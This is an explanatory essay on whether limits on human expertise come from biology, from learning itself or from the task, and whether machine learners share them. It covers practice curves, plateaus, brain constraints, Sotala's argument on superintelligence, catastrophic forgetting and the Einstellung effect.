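# Limits on human expertise and whether machine learners share them

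## What counts as a limit on expertise

Expertise is the reliably superior performance that a person acquires by learning the tasks of one field. Psychologists have studied how people acquire it since the 1890s, when Bryan and Harter followed telegraph operators learning Morse code. Later studies found much the same pattern in cigar-making, mental arithmetic and brain-training games. People who practise a skill improve quickly, then slowly, then often not at all, and many get worse as they age. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the human brain and the shortness of human life, some think that any learner would slow down in the same way, and others point to how people train and what they can find out from their tasks. The disagreement now matters in practice because machines that learn would escape a limit set by human biology but not one set by the task.

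### Who counts as an expert

Bourne, Kole and Healy (2014), in *Expertise*, define expertise as elite or exceptionally high performance in a given domain, and note that people usually agree on who the experts are. But reputation is a poor guide to performance. Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, reports that wine experts who could not see the label did only slightly better than regular wine drinkers at telling wines apart, and that physics professors at Berkeley did not consistently beat students on introductory problems. Because of problems like these, Ericsson and Smith had proposed in 1991 that researchers look for reproducibly superior performance on representative tasks. In chess, that means giving players of different strengths the same unfamiliar position and seeing who finds the best move. This definition doesn't depend on titles or years of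 service, so it can also be applied to machines.

Most people who take up a skill never become experts. Ericsson describes the usual course of learning in three phases, which he takes from Fitts and Posner. Beginners try to understand what the activity demands and to avoid gross mistakes. With more experience, they make fewer mistakes and need to concentrate less. Finally, their performance becomes largely automatic and hard to change deliberately. People often reach an acceptable level at driving, tennis or typing in under 50 hours and then stay there. Most professionals reach an average level over months or years and stay at it for the rest of their careers. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who wrote *Hereditary Genius*, thought this plateau was each person's inborn maximum.

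### The power law of practice

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that one formula describes the slowing in a wide range of tasks. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, call it the power law of practice:

T = A + B·N^(−α)

N is the number of the trial, counting from one, and T is the time that trial takes. A is the asymptote, the time that T approaches with practice but never goes below. B is the part of the first trial's time that practice can remove, so the first trial takes A + B. The exponent α is the learning rate. Newell and Rosenbloom put it between 0 and 1 depending on the task, where 0 means no learning and higher values mean T falls more steeply.

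Some numbers help here. Roessingh and Hilburn (2000), in *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications*, draw a sample curve with B at 100 seconds and α at 0.5. Add an asymptote of 5 seconds and the formula gives these times:

| Trial | Time for the trial (seconds) | Time that practice could still remove (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.00 | 100.00 |
| 100 | 15.00 | 10.00 |
| 1,000 | 8.16 | 3.16 |
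| 9,000 | 6.05 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 40,000 | 5.50 | 0.50 |

Over the first thousand trials the learner gets almost 97 seconds faster. The tenth thousand, from trial 9,000 to trial 10,000, saves about a twentieth of a second, roughly 1,800 times less for the same number of trials. The gains shrink this quickly because of the exponent, α. When α is 0.5, the learner has to quadruple the total number of trials to halve the time that practice could still remove. That takes another 300 trials at trial 100 and another 30,000 at trial 10,000. The formula has no term for fatigue, boredom or aging, so none of them explains the shrinking gains in this example.

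The law applies only to speed on a fixed task at a fixed standard of accuracy, and only when the learner is free to set the pace. Roessingh and Hilburn give the example of a pilot flying a standard pattern around an airfield under air traffic control. The circuit takes about the same time whether the pilot is good or bad, so the law does not apply.

### Whose curve is it?

Researchers have also long disputed whether any individual follows the power law. The main rival is an exponential curve, in which each trial closes the same share of the remaining gap. *Playing off the curve*, a study of chess ratings, illustrates this with players who each year gain about 20% of the points they have yet to gain. Someone who starts at 1,000 and is heading for 1,500 would gain 100 points in the first year, 80 in the second and 64 in the third. Under the power law, the share closed per trial is α/N, so it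 shrinks with practice. With the numbers above, it is about 5% at trial 10 and 0.005% at trial 10,000. An exponential learner therefore soon has almost nothing left to gain, while a power-law learner keeps improving by amounts that hardly anyone would notice.

Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged their data across participants, and the power law fit those averages better than the exponential in all 15 of their experiments. Averaging alone can produce that result. Suppose two learners both start 100 seconds above their asymptotes, and one closes half of the remaining gap in every session while the other closes a tenth. Their average gap shrinks by 30% in the first session but by only about 10% in the eleventh, because by then the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain. The average improvement slows much as it would under a power law, even though neither learner's rate has changed.

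In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves to each person separately in 17 data sets and found that the exponential did better for most people. They later reanalysed the same data with Nathan Evans, using a method that accounts for how flexible each formula is. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that exponential forms fit best in 15 of the 17 sets, usually in a version with a slow start before the rapid gains. That is fairly strong evidence for the kind of task in those experiments. But in laboratory studies, experimenters often tell people the best strategy at the outset, which removes one of the main reasons a curve might go flat and then rise again.

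Learning curves look rougher outside the laboratory. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 records from the brain-training site Lumosity, each covering 500 plays of one game. A single power law fitted the average curve for each game almost perfectly, but it fitted individual players much less well. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, one smooth curve was the best fit for only 14% to 22% of players, depending on the game. The rest were better described by a series of separate curves. At 78% of the joins between curves, the player's score first dropped, and in over 80% of cases the new curve overtook the old one within 50 plays. Donner and Hardy interpret the joins as changes of strategy, which is plausible, but they had only the scores and could not observe how people played. Within each piece, power laws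 fitted very slightly better than exponentials (90.6% of the variance against 90.4%, after subtracting noise), so the exact formula is not quite settled.

Averages can also mislead because people drop out. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a 2026 study of Chinese classrooms, pupils' mean accuracy on a given pitch rose from 0.656 at the first attempt to 0.704 at the fifth and 0.727 at the thirtieth. But only 11.8% of the records ran to thirty attempts, so some of the late gain may have appeared only because the better pupils kept going.

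Both camps agree that a learner's gains get smaller while the learner keeps to one method, and for the study of limits this matters more than the choice of formula. What happens when the learner changes methods is a separate question.

### Plateaus and asymptotes

In *Plateaus and Asymptotes* (2017), the cognitive scientist Wayne Gray distinguishes plateaus from asymptotes. A plateau is a stretch of practice without improvement that a change of method or conditions could end. An asymptote is a level that performance approaches but cannot pass with any amount of further practice. The idea goes back at least to 1913, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote of "spurious limits" in schools and industry. He thought real limits were rare, and he attributed the spurious ones to people having more important things to do, not caring enough, or not understanding the methods that would help.

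High jumping is the standard example. In *The Essence of Interaction in Boundedly Complex, Dynamic Task Environments*, Gray, Lindstedt and colleagues recall that in the 1960s the world record was rising by tiny amounts, mostly because more people were competing and training harder. Humans seemed close to the greatest height they could jump. Then in 1968 Dick Fosbury went over the bar backwards, and jumpers who copied the "Fosbury flop" went higher. The old techniques, rather than the human body, had reached their limit, but nobody could have known that from the records in 1967.

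People can also stay on a plateau when they know a better method exists. Someone who has typed for years with two fingers, looking at the keys, has become fast at it. Touch typing would eventually be faster, but it is much slower at first, and Gray and colleagues cite evidence that this temporary loss of speed is the main reason people give up and go back to their old habit. The typist's speed then stays flat for decades, just as it would if two-finger typing were the fastest method possible.

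The A in a fitted practice curve may therefore not be the learner's limit. It is an asymptote for the method the learner was using, under the conditions of the experiment. A learner who finds a better method starts a new curve with a new A. Donner and Hardy saw roughly this pattern, as the later pieces tended towards higher levels than the earlier ones.

Even for a single method, the data often cannot determine where the curve will level off. Evans and colleagues show both formulas fitted to one person's times on a motor-learning task. The exponential curve levels off at a median of 1.71 seconds and the power curve at 0.11 seconds. They consider the lower figure implausible, and they are surely right, but that judgement depends on knowledge about human hands. The curve's apparent shape also depends on how performance is measured. If an instructor counts correct Morse signals in two-hour blocks,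 ten hours of practice give five points, which may climb steadily. Five-minute blocks give 120 points, and Roessingh and Hilburn note that the same operator may now show dips, peaks and plateaus. In the worked example above, ordinary variation between trials would hide a gain of a twentieth of a second per thousand trials, so an observer would call the curve flat while the learner was still improving.

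Learning curves are no easier to interpret for machines than for people, because the level a program reaches can depend on the goal it is given. Gray's group trained a Tetris program that levelled off at about 100,000 points when its goal was to clear lines, but peaked at around 200,000 when its goal was to score points.

The only way to find out whether a flat stretch is a plateau or an asymptote is to change something, such as the method, the feedback, the tools or the goal, and see whether performance improves. An improvement proves that the stretch was a plateau, but a failure to improve is much weaker evidence of an asymptote, because there may be a method that nobody has tried. A claim to have found an asymptote therefore needs a reason as well as a flat curve, such as a known speed of nerve conduction or a proof that the task allows no better score.

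### What a learner is made of

Some explanations for limits on expertise involve the learner's memory and plasticity. In people, working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once, such as the running total in a sum. Long-term memory keeps facts, patterns and movements for days or decades, and experts rely on it heavily. Plasticity is a learner's capacity to change in response to experience. In a brain, this change is physical, and much of it occurs in the connections between nerve cells.

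An artificial learner is a machine system whose performance comes from training on data or experience. Most current ones are neural networks, which store what they have learned in adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with a target or a reward and shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have done better, repeating this an enormous number of times. In a typical language model, the weights then stay fixed while people use it, but the model can still take in new information through its context window, the text it can read at one time. Weights are somewhat like long-term memory and the context window is somewhat like working memory, but a context window can hold a whole book word for word, and a person's long-term memory keeps changing while they work.

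Because of these differences, the same flat curve can have very different implications for a machine. The Astral Codex Ten post *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference* considers whether skills stop improving because people forget old material and confuse similar items. Such forgetting might be specific to brains, but confusion between similar items seems more general. The essay mentions an image generator that turned any picture with a reindeer into a Christmas scene. A doctor who confuses two diseases might have a different problem if the symptoms overlap so much that no amount of memory would separate them. We therefore need to ask whether a given limit comes from the human body, from learning itself, or from the training and the task.

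## The view that the limits come from human bodies and lifetimes

A human expert has one brain, uses it for less than a century and cannot copy what it has learned into anyone else's. These constraints come from human biology, not from the demands of fields such as chess or surgery. If they explain why human expertise stops where it does, a learner built differently could go further.

### Time, computation and communication

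The psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many features of human thinking to three constraints. People have limited time to learn, brains with fixed computing power, and no way to transfer the contents of one brain directly to another. All vertebrates share these constraints, but machines do not have to.

A short lifetime limits how much experience people can learn from. They must learn everything they know in well under a million hours, since a million hours is 114 years without sleep. Often they have far less time, because some things, such as recognising a tiger, are too dangerous to learn from thousands of examples. A learner with so little data has to rely on inductive bias, which is whatever influences its conclusions other than the data. A newborn gazelle relies almost entirely on inductive bias when it gets up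 and runs. Griffiths suggests thinking of evolution as an earlier round of training, on far more data than any individual sees, which leaves each newborn ready to learn quickly. Engineers can often collect more data for a machine instead. They trained the language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

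A short life also makes some new methods not worth learning, because the learner won't have enough later occasions to use them. Griffiths therefore expects people to explore less and rely more on what they already know as they get older. Suppose a two-finger typist would lose 40 hours of work by switching to touch typing, then save ten minutes a day. Making up the lost time would take 240 working days, so a typist who retires in six months should keep using two fingers. That typist's speed will stay flat even if their brain is as good as ever. A machine that could pass its skills on to its successors would have much longer to make up the time lost to learning.

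Limited computation restricts which methods people can use. Mathematicians and programmers have shown that every position of a Rubik's cube has a solution of 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions follow no simple pattern and are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that break the problem into subgoals, such as completing one side, and fit in a short booklet. Practice makes a solver faster at carrying out such a method, but it won't bring the number of moves down to 20. This asymptote fairly clearly comes from the brain, because a better method exists and people can't run it.

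Griffiths treats human thinking as a good use of scarce resources, and borrows a formula from computer science to say what that means. A sensible thinker chooses the computation c that gives the highest value of:

max over a of E(u | a, c) − cost(c)

Here a is an action, u is how good the outcome is, and E(u | a, c) is how good the thinker expects the outcome of that action to be after doing the computation. For example, a chess player might expect another minute of thought to raise their average result from 0.60 of a point to 0.62. They should use the minute now only if saving it for later in the game would add less than 0.02. If computation took less time, they would do more of it and often play better. On this account, some human errors result from stopping at a sensible time.

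The third constraint makes the other two worse, because a person who runs out of time or brainpower cannot connect to another brain. Griffiths argues that teaching, language, writing and scientific journals all exist partly to get around this. A Go player can learn from games that people played centuries ago, but only by studying the records one at a time. Machines can skip this step, because engineers can copy what one system has learned to another and combine experience that many systems gathered in parallel.

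These constraints depend on a learner's circumstances as well as on what it is made of. Griffiths points out that a space probe would face much the same problems as a person, because it has little power, a slow link to Earth and decisions to make on its own. Data about particle physics and cosmology are scarce for people and machines alike. So a machine escapes the constraints only when someone gives it more data, more computation or a fast connection to other machines.

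### Neurons, processors and copies

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times faster. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Bostrom also argues that engineers could expand a digital mind's memory and processing power, edit its software and duplicate it. Each copy would start with everything its predecessors had learned. Better architectures and learning algorithms are harder to predict, but Bostrom thinks they could matter more than raw speed.

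If thought sped up by the full factor of ten million, a machine would do in one second what takes a person almost four months. But the ratio compares only the speed of individual parts. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons working at the same time, and each one combines signals from many others before it fires, while a processor core does only a few simple operations per cycle. How quickly a machine thinks therefore also depends on how many operations a thought takes. Speed also helps only if the method is sound, since a doctor with a mistaken theory of a disease would still make the wrong diagnosis if they thought faster.

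Copying seems to me the more important advantage, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has explained why brains lack it. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's distinction between two ways of storing knowledge. In an ordinary computer, the same program or set of weights runs on any suitable machine, so the knowledge survives when one machine breaks. A system can also learn to exploit quirks of its hardware, such as irregular wiring, but its weights are then useless on any other machine. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because "it dies with the hardware".

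No two people's brains are wired identically, so a surgeon's skill couldn't be copied into a student's brain even if a scanner could read the strength of every connection in the surgeon's. The student has to be taught by the surgeon and practise for years. In contrast, a thousand copies of one digital neural network can each work on different cases and then pool the changes to their weights, so that every copy learns from all the cases.

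Digital hardware uses extra energy to make trained systems copyable. According to *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), a paper on a more brain-like way of training networks, mortal computation, which ties what a system learns to its particular hardware, could save a substantial amount of energy, but nobody could then copy the trained system to millions of machines. Engineers who built such hardware would be deliberately giving their machines one of the main human limits. This suggests that the limit comes from a design choice, although digital hardware was never an option in human evolution.

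### Why brains cannot simply grow

Evolution could in principle have given people larger or faster brains. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reviews the obstacles, starting with the birth canal, which a baby's head has to fit through, and then energy. An adult's brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the calories the body burns at rest. A newborn's brain uses 65%.

Wiring is a subtler problem. If a brain had 100 times as many neurons and each one still connected to the same fraction of the others, it would need 10,000 times as many connections. Brains avoid this by grouping neurons into specialised areas with few long-distance links between them. Even so, wiring takes up a growing share of the volume as brains get bigger. Signals also have further to travel, and speeding them up takes a lot of energy. Doubling the width of an axon, the long fibre that carries a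 neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signals only about 40% faster. Doubling the speed therefore takes about four times the energy.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they would also be noisier. Neurons produce their signals with ion channels, tiny protein valves that heat can flip open or shut at random. A large neuron has so many channels that these random changes average out. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single channel opening at random can then set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than 100.

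There is some evidence that the brain's wiring affects how well individuals think. Edward Bullmore's group measured communication between brain areas in 29 healthy people and found that those with the fastest and most direct connections had the best working memory. A study led by Martijn van den Heuvel linked shorter paths between areas to higher IQ. These are correlations, one of them from a very small sample, but they fit the view that biology limits people.

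Some of the physical limits apply to machines too. According to Scientific American, transistors also become unreliable when they shrink, and at about 10 nanometres the presence or absence of a single boron atom can change how one behaves. But engineers can switch to a new material or add another building full of chips, whereas evolution can only modify existing parts, and animals have relied on neurons for more than half a billion years.

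### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister studied the limits by estimating how much information people express in what they do. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, their survey *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* found rates of around 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing, movement, perception and memory. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

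The estimate counts only choices that change the outcome of the task. For typing, it counts which key a person presses but not how hard. Suppose a fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second. English text is so predictable that each letter carries roughly one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A million hours of nonstop typing at that rate would produce 4.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

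Fingers, eyes and memory have little in common physically, so the similar rates suggest a bottleneck in the brain. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* raises the possibility that the speed at which people form their next decision scales more slowly than the equipment for reading brain signals. In that case, connecting a person to a computer would not remove the bottleneck.

However, 10 bits per second is a limit on speed, and much of expertise is about quality. A chess position with 32 legal moves offers at most five bits of choice to beginners and grandmasters alike, so the bit count does not measure how much better the grandmaster's move is. The estimate is a good reason to expect machines to type or read through records faster than people, but it does not show that they would make better decisions.

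### Sotala's argument

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, connects these facts about brains to the psychology of expertise. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Experts rely on mental representations that they have learned through practice and feedback. These let them recognise a situation and see what to do.
2. When a situation is unfamiliar, experts use their representations to run mental simulations of what might happen.
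3. Machine learning systems also learn models of the world, so their expertise will probably depend on the same two abilities.
4. Biology restricts both abilities in people. Working memory limits the size of a simulation, and features of the brain limit how quickly someone can learn new representations.
5. Restrictions such as the birth canal have nothing to do with how useful further intelligence would be.
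6. It would therefore be a coincidence if the returns to intelligence ran out exactly where human biology stopped.
7. So machines could probably learn faster than people and become better experts.

For the first step, Sotala uses a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant and his crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, with little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor collapsed moments later, because the main fire was in the basement. He had learned what kitchen fires are like so well that he noticed the mismatch before he could explain it.

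Klein's work also provides the evidence for steps two and four. People's mental simulations tend to involve around three causal factors and six changes of state. When Poland moved to a market economy, one professor predicted the results fairly well by thinking through inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less skilled experts considered only the first two and could not run a simulation. Klein suspects that working memory limits people to about three factors, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. Sotala adds that working memory may depend on how the brain organises information rather than on its raw capacity, in which case adding memory chips to a machine would not be enough.

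Steps one to three are plausible, although a machine might find methods that resemble neither human representations nor human simulations. That would weaken the comparison but not the conclusion, since Sotala's conclusion requires only that human-like methods be good enough. Most of the dispute is about steps five and six.

### What the coincidence argument proves

If biology limits human intelligence and something else determines when more intelligence stops being useful, the two levels are unlikely to match. But the level at which more intelligence stops being useful could be below the human limit as well as above it. To rule out that it is below, Sotala needs evidence that more intelligence still helps at the top of the human range.

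The evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed over 5,000 exceptionally able Americans for decades. Sotala compares the bottom and top quarters of a group who were all in the top 1% for ability, and adds results for a separate group at the level of one person in 10,000:

| Group | Doctorates | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
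| General population | About 1% | – | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| One in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

These large differences make it unlikely that the returns had already disappeared, but they probably overstate how much better the most able people perform. Universities award a fixed number of tenured posts to the candidates they rank highest, so a small advantage in ability can produce a large advantage in success. The top quarter won tenure at more than seven times the rate of the bottom quarter, but that does not mean they were seven times better at research.

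Sotala also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Yudkowsky argues that evolution cannot have needed exponentially more hardware for each step forward, because the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This is a fair point against the idea that returns collapse quickly. But if Griffiths is right that culture lets people accumulate what others have learned, some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from thousands of generations of shared knowledge, and the brain comparison overstates what a better brain achieves by itself.

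Step five's claim that the causes are separate is also questionable. Evolution tends to stop enlarging a brain when the extra food it needs and the more dangerous births would reduce survival and reproduction more than the larger brain would improve them. The point where brain growth stops therefore depends partly on the returns, so the match would not be pure chance. Sotala concedes something close to this, noting that returns may have been diminishing all along while still being large enough for evolution to keep enlarging the brain. Laughlin also expects diminishing returns from bigger brains rather than a hard limit.

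A weaker argument still holds after this concession. If evolution stopped increasing human intelligence because births were dangerous and food was scarce, then more intelligence would still have been useful, and a machine that runs on electricity could keep improving. Machines are therefore likely to have a higher limit. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, is more direct evidence, but only for one game. It had also practised for the equivalent of many human lifetimes, so its victory does not show how much of the gap between them came from biology.

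The coincidence argument works equally well whether the best possible doctor is slightly better than today's best or a thousand times better, so it doesn't establish how far above people the ceiling lies. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom thinks that nobody knows how intelligent a biological or synthetic mind could be, but that synthetic minds could be much more intelligent than people.

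Comparing parts also reveals little about how much computation a working mind needs. Machines don't have to copy brains, but estimates for copying one show how uncertain the amount is. Before writing the expertise paper, Sotala had cited an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that a digital copy of a human brain would need between 10^18 and 10^25 operations per second. The top of that range is ten million times the bottom, so the uncertainty is as large as the speed advantage Bostrom describes.

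A 2018 post, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, makes a similar objection about time. It argues that even if the best and worst human minds are close together on the full scale of possible intelligence, we can't infer from this how long it takes to build a machine that crosses the gap. One reader replied that any sensible measure of distance should be related to the time needed to cover it. That seems right, but the relation could be loose. The post also points out that more hardware speeds up only work that can run in parallel. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole job more than ten times faster. Experiments on real patients or materials also take time, however many processors are available.

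Sotala's conclusions became more cautious between versions. In the 2016 draft, Sotala wrote that scenarios in which AI takes over within days or weeks "seem to remain within the range of plausibility". In the peer-reviewed version, Sotala wrote that there was a reasonable chance that AI would substantially outperform people in many fields, and that the speed would depend on progress in hardware and algorithms. The coincidence argument supports the later conclusion much better than the earlier one.

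A further difficulty for this view is that most people stop improving long before their bodies or lifespans limit them. Someone who stops improving at tennis after 50 hours has used less than a hundredth of one percent of an 80-year life. The Fosbury flop let high jumpers clear greater heights with the same kind of body. A lack of time may explain why a typist close to retirement keeps using two fingers, but most two-fingered typists of 25 don't switch either, even though they have four decades in which to recover the 40 hours it takes to learn touch typing.

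## The view that the limits come with learning itself

One view is that the limits come with learning itself, because any learner with a finite memory has to store new skills alongside old ones, and each can damage the other. Young two-fingered typists, for example, have a well-practised habit that interferes with every attempt at touch typing. On this view, faster hardware would not remove the problem, so machines should run into similar limits.

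### The stability–plasticity dilemma

A learner needs enough plasticity to learn new things, but too much makes it overwrite what it already knows. Researchers call this tradeoff between learning and retention the stability–plasticity dilemma. Neural networks can show a severe form of overwriting called catastrophic forgetting, in which performance on one task collapses after training on a second.

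A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it scores patients for a disease by adding up a weight for fever and a weight for rash, counting only the symptoms the patient has. A score of 1 means the patient has the disease and 0 means they don't. In task A, every patient has a fever alone and has the disease. In task B, every patient has both a fever and a rash, and has something else. Both weights start at 0. After each patient, the training rule adjusts the weight of every symptom that the patient has:

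change in weight = 0.25 × (right answer − score)

The first patient in task A scores 0 instead of 1, so the fever weight rises by 0.25. The second scores 0.25, so it rises by another 0.19. After enough patients it is practically 1. The rash weight stays at 0, because nobody in task A has a rash. Training then switches to task B:

| Patients seen in task B | Fever weight | Rash weight | Score for fever and rash (should be 0) | Score for fever alone (should be 1) |
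|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.563 | −0.438 | 0.125 | 0.563 |
| Many | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network scores the first patient in task B too high, but the error doesn't show which weight caused it, so the rule lowers both equally. By the end, the network gets task B right but scores a patient with only a fever at 0.5, halfway between having the disease and not having it. It has lost half of what it learned in task A, although no patient in task B contradicted it.

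A fever weight of 1 and a rash weight of −1 would have handled both tasks, so the network had enough capacity and the problem came from the order of training. A network with only a fever weight would have lacked that capacity, because it would give both groups the same score whatever the order of training.

Forgetting can be much worse than this. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) constructs a worst-case sequence of tasks. A single setting of the weights could solve them all, but a simple classifier never gets near that setting, however many tasks it sees. For a milder kind of data, *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) derives limits on how much a network forgets, which depend on its width, the number of examples and the number of tasks. More examples of the later tasks help reduce forgetting of the earlier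 ones, even when the tasks have nothing in common.

### Finite memory in a large world

The obvious answer is a bigger memory, and Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, worked out how much bigger. They proved that for some families of tasks, a learner that goes through about k tasks once each needs an amount of memory at least proportional to:

k·d·b / ε

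Here d measures how complex the rules to be learned can be, b is the number of bits needed to store one example, and ε is the error rate allowed on each task. A hundred tasks therefore take about a hundred times as much memory as one, which is about what the learner would need if it kept a separate network for every task.

The proof models a learner's memory as a message. Alice has seen the early tasks and sends Bob a summary. Bob adds the last task and sends a summary to Charlie, who has to classify one new example. Alice doesn't know which of her tasks the example will come from, so a short message from her almost certainly leaves out what Charlie needs. Bob can compensate only by sending a very long message. The result covers the worst case, and real tasks often overlap, as French and Spanish do. But it rules out any general method for a learner of fixed size to accumulate unlimited skills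 in one pass.

A second argument starts from the fact that learners are part of the world they learn about. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models a learner as a small program running inside a larger computation. The surrounding world has more capacity than the learner, however large the learner is. The paper proposes a measure called interactivity, which is high when a learner's behaviour is complex but the learner can still predict it from past experience. On this measure, a learner that stops learning always does worse than it could. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) splits the error of a learner with finite capacity into two parts, one resembling forgetting and the other resembling loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new tasks.

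If this is right, no learner can ever learn enough to escape the dilemma. However, Lewandowski and colleagues chose a measure that rewards continual adaptation, which not every field requires. The rules of chess don't change, so a learner could in principle reach a fixed strategy that nobody can beat. The argument is stronger for medicine or business, where knowledge goes out of date. The researchers' experiments also suggest that a network's design affects how well it keeps adapting. Ordinary deep networks struggled to do so, while deep linear networks, a simpler kind, did better as they got larger.

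### A fast store and a slow store

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains manage the dilemma with two complementary learning systems. One, the hippocampus, records individual events quickly and keeps them separate. The other, the neocortex, changes a little with each experience and gradually learns what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep the hippocampus reactivates recent memories, and the neocortex learns from them in small steps while also revisiting older material. This would explain why people with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep much older ones.

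McClelland and colleagues illustrated the theory with a network that had learned facts about birds and fish. When they trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, it learned quickly but lost some of its knowledge of other animals. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, but it kept what it already knew.

The same method fixes the problem in the two-weight network. Suppose a fast store keeps some patients from task A, and training alternates between the two tasks, finishing each before going back to the other. A patient with only a fever scores 0.5 after the first round, as before, then 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. The error halves each round, and the weights approach 1 and −1.

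People also seem to benefit from mixing what they practise. *Training Humans and Machines* (Nikolaidis, 2018) describes an experiment in which learners who practised movements in random order improved more slowly than those who practised them in fixed blocks, but did better on a test ten days later.

On this theory, the neocortex learns slowly partly because learning faster would make it forget other skills faster. A machine that stores everything in shared weights has the same trade-off, so it needs either a fast store of its own or some other way to revisit old material. Engineers have built such stores, and Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng trace the practice of retraining networks on old data back to the 1995 theory. A language model's context window also works a little like a hippocampus, but a typical model doesn't transfer the new facts in it to the weights.

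### Which shortcuts would more computation remove?

Limited computation also affects what a learner does with its knowledge. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) sets out a five-step research method based on Griffiths's idea that people make good use of scarce mental resources. The researcher states the problem that a mind has to solve, guesses which mental operations are available and how much of those resources each one uses, and works out the best procedure under those assumptions. The researcher then compares that procedure with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they don't match. As in Griffiths's formula, the best procedure is the one with the highest expected value after subtracting a penalty for the mental resources it uses.

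The burden of a decision procedure depends on how long it takes, which mental resources it uses and how useful those resources would be for other tasks. People don't have to work this out before every decision, because evolution and experience have already given them rules of thumb that roughly take these factors into account.

One such rule is to take the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths imagine someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. The second pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so they take it without looking at the other five. If considering another gamble would take ten cents' worth of effort and raise the expected winnings by five cents, stopping is the right choice. If thinking took a hundredth of the effort, the same person should consider all seven, so this shortcut would disappear in a fast machine. The habit of thinking only about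 the best and worst outcomes would also disappear, if its cause is limited attention.

Other shortcuts would remain useful no matter how much computing power a learner had. If revealing each gamble cost ten cents, there would still be a reason to reveal only a few. Doctors likewise order a few tests instead of every possible one because each test costs money and may harm the patient. Time can also be limited. In a common experiment, people judge whether more dots on a noisy screen are moving left or right, and waiting makes them more accurate but leaves less time for other trials. A faster processor could make better use of each image but could not make the next one arrive sooner. More computation also can't replace missing experience.

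Even where memory limits a learner, adding more may not be enough. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) shows mathematically that a learner approaches ideal performance if its memory grows faster than the complexity of its world. Otherwise, it can fall further behind the ideal even as its memory grows. A machine with a thousand times the memory of its predecessor might therefore master the old problems but still need shortcuts for the harder ones people then give it.

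It is uncertain how much human error this approach explains. Lieder and Griffiths present it as a method, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. A researcher who can keep revising the assumed penalty for time and effort can make almost any habit look sensible. Some results also don't fit the approach well. In the experiments with moving dots, people gather more evidence than the best strategy requires.

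### When a good solution hides a better one

Experts' knowledge might also make them rigid. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water using imaginary jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example with jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, pour off 21 units, and then pour off 3 units twice. After five problems that worked this way, over 80% of participants kept using the method on problems with a much shorter solution. When they then got a problem that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that hadn't done the five introductory problems. Psychologists call this blocking of a better solution by a familiar one the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

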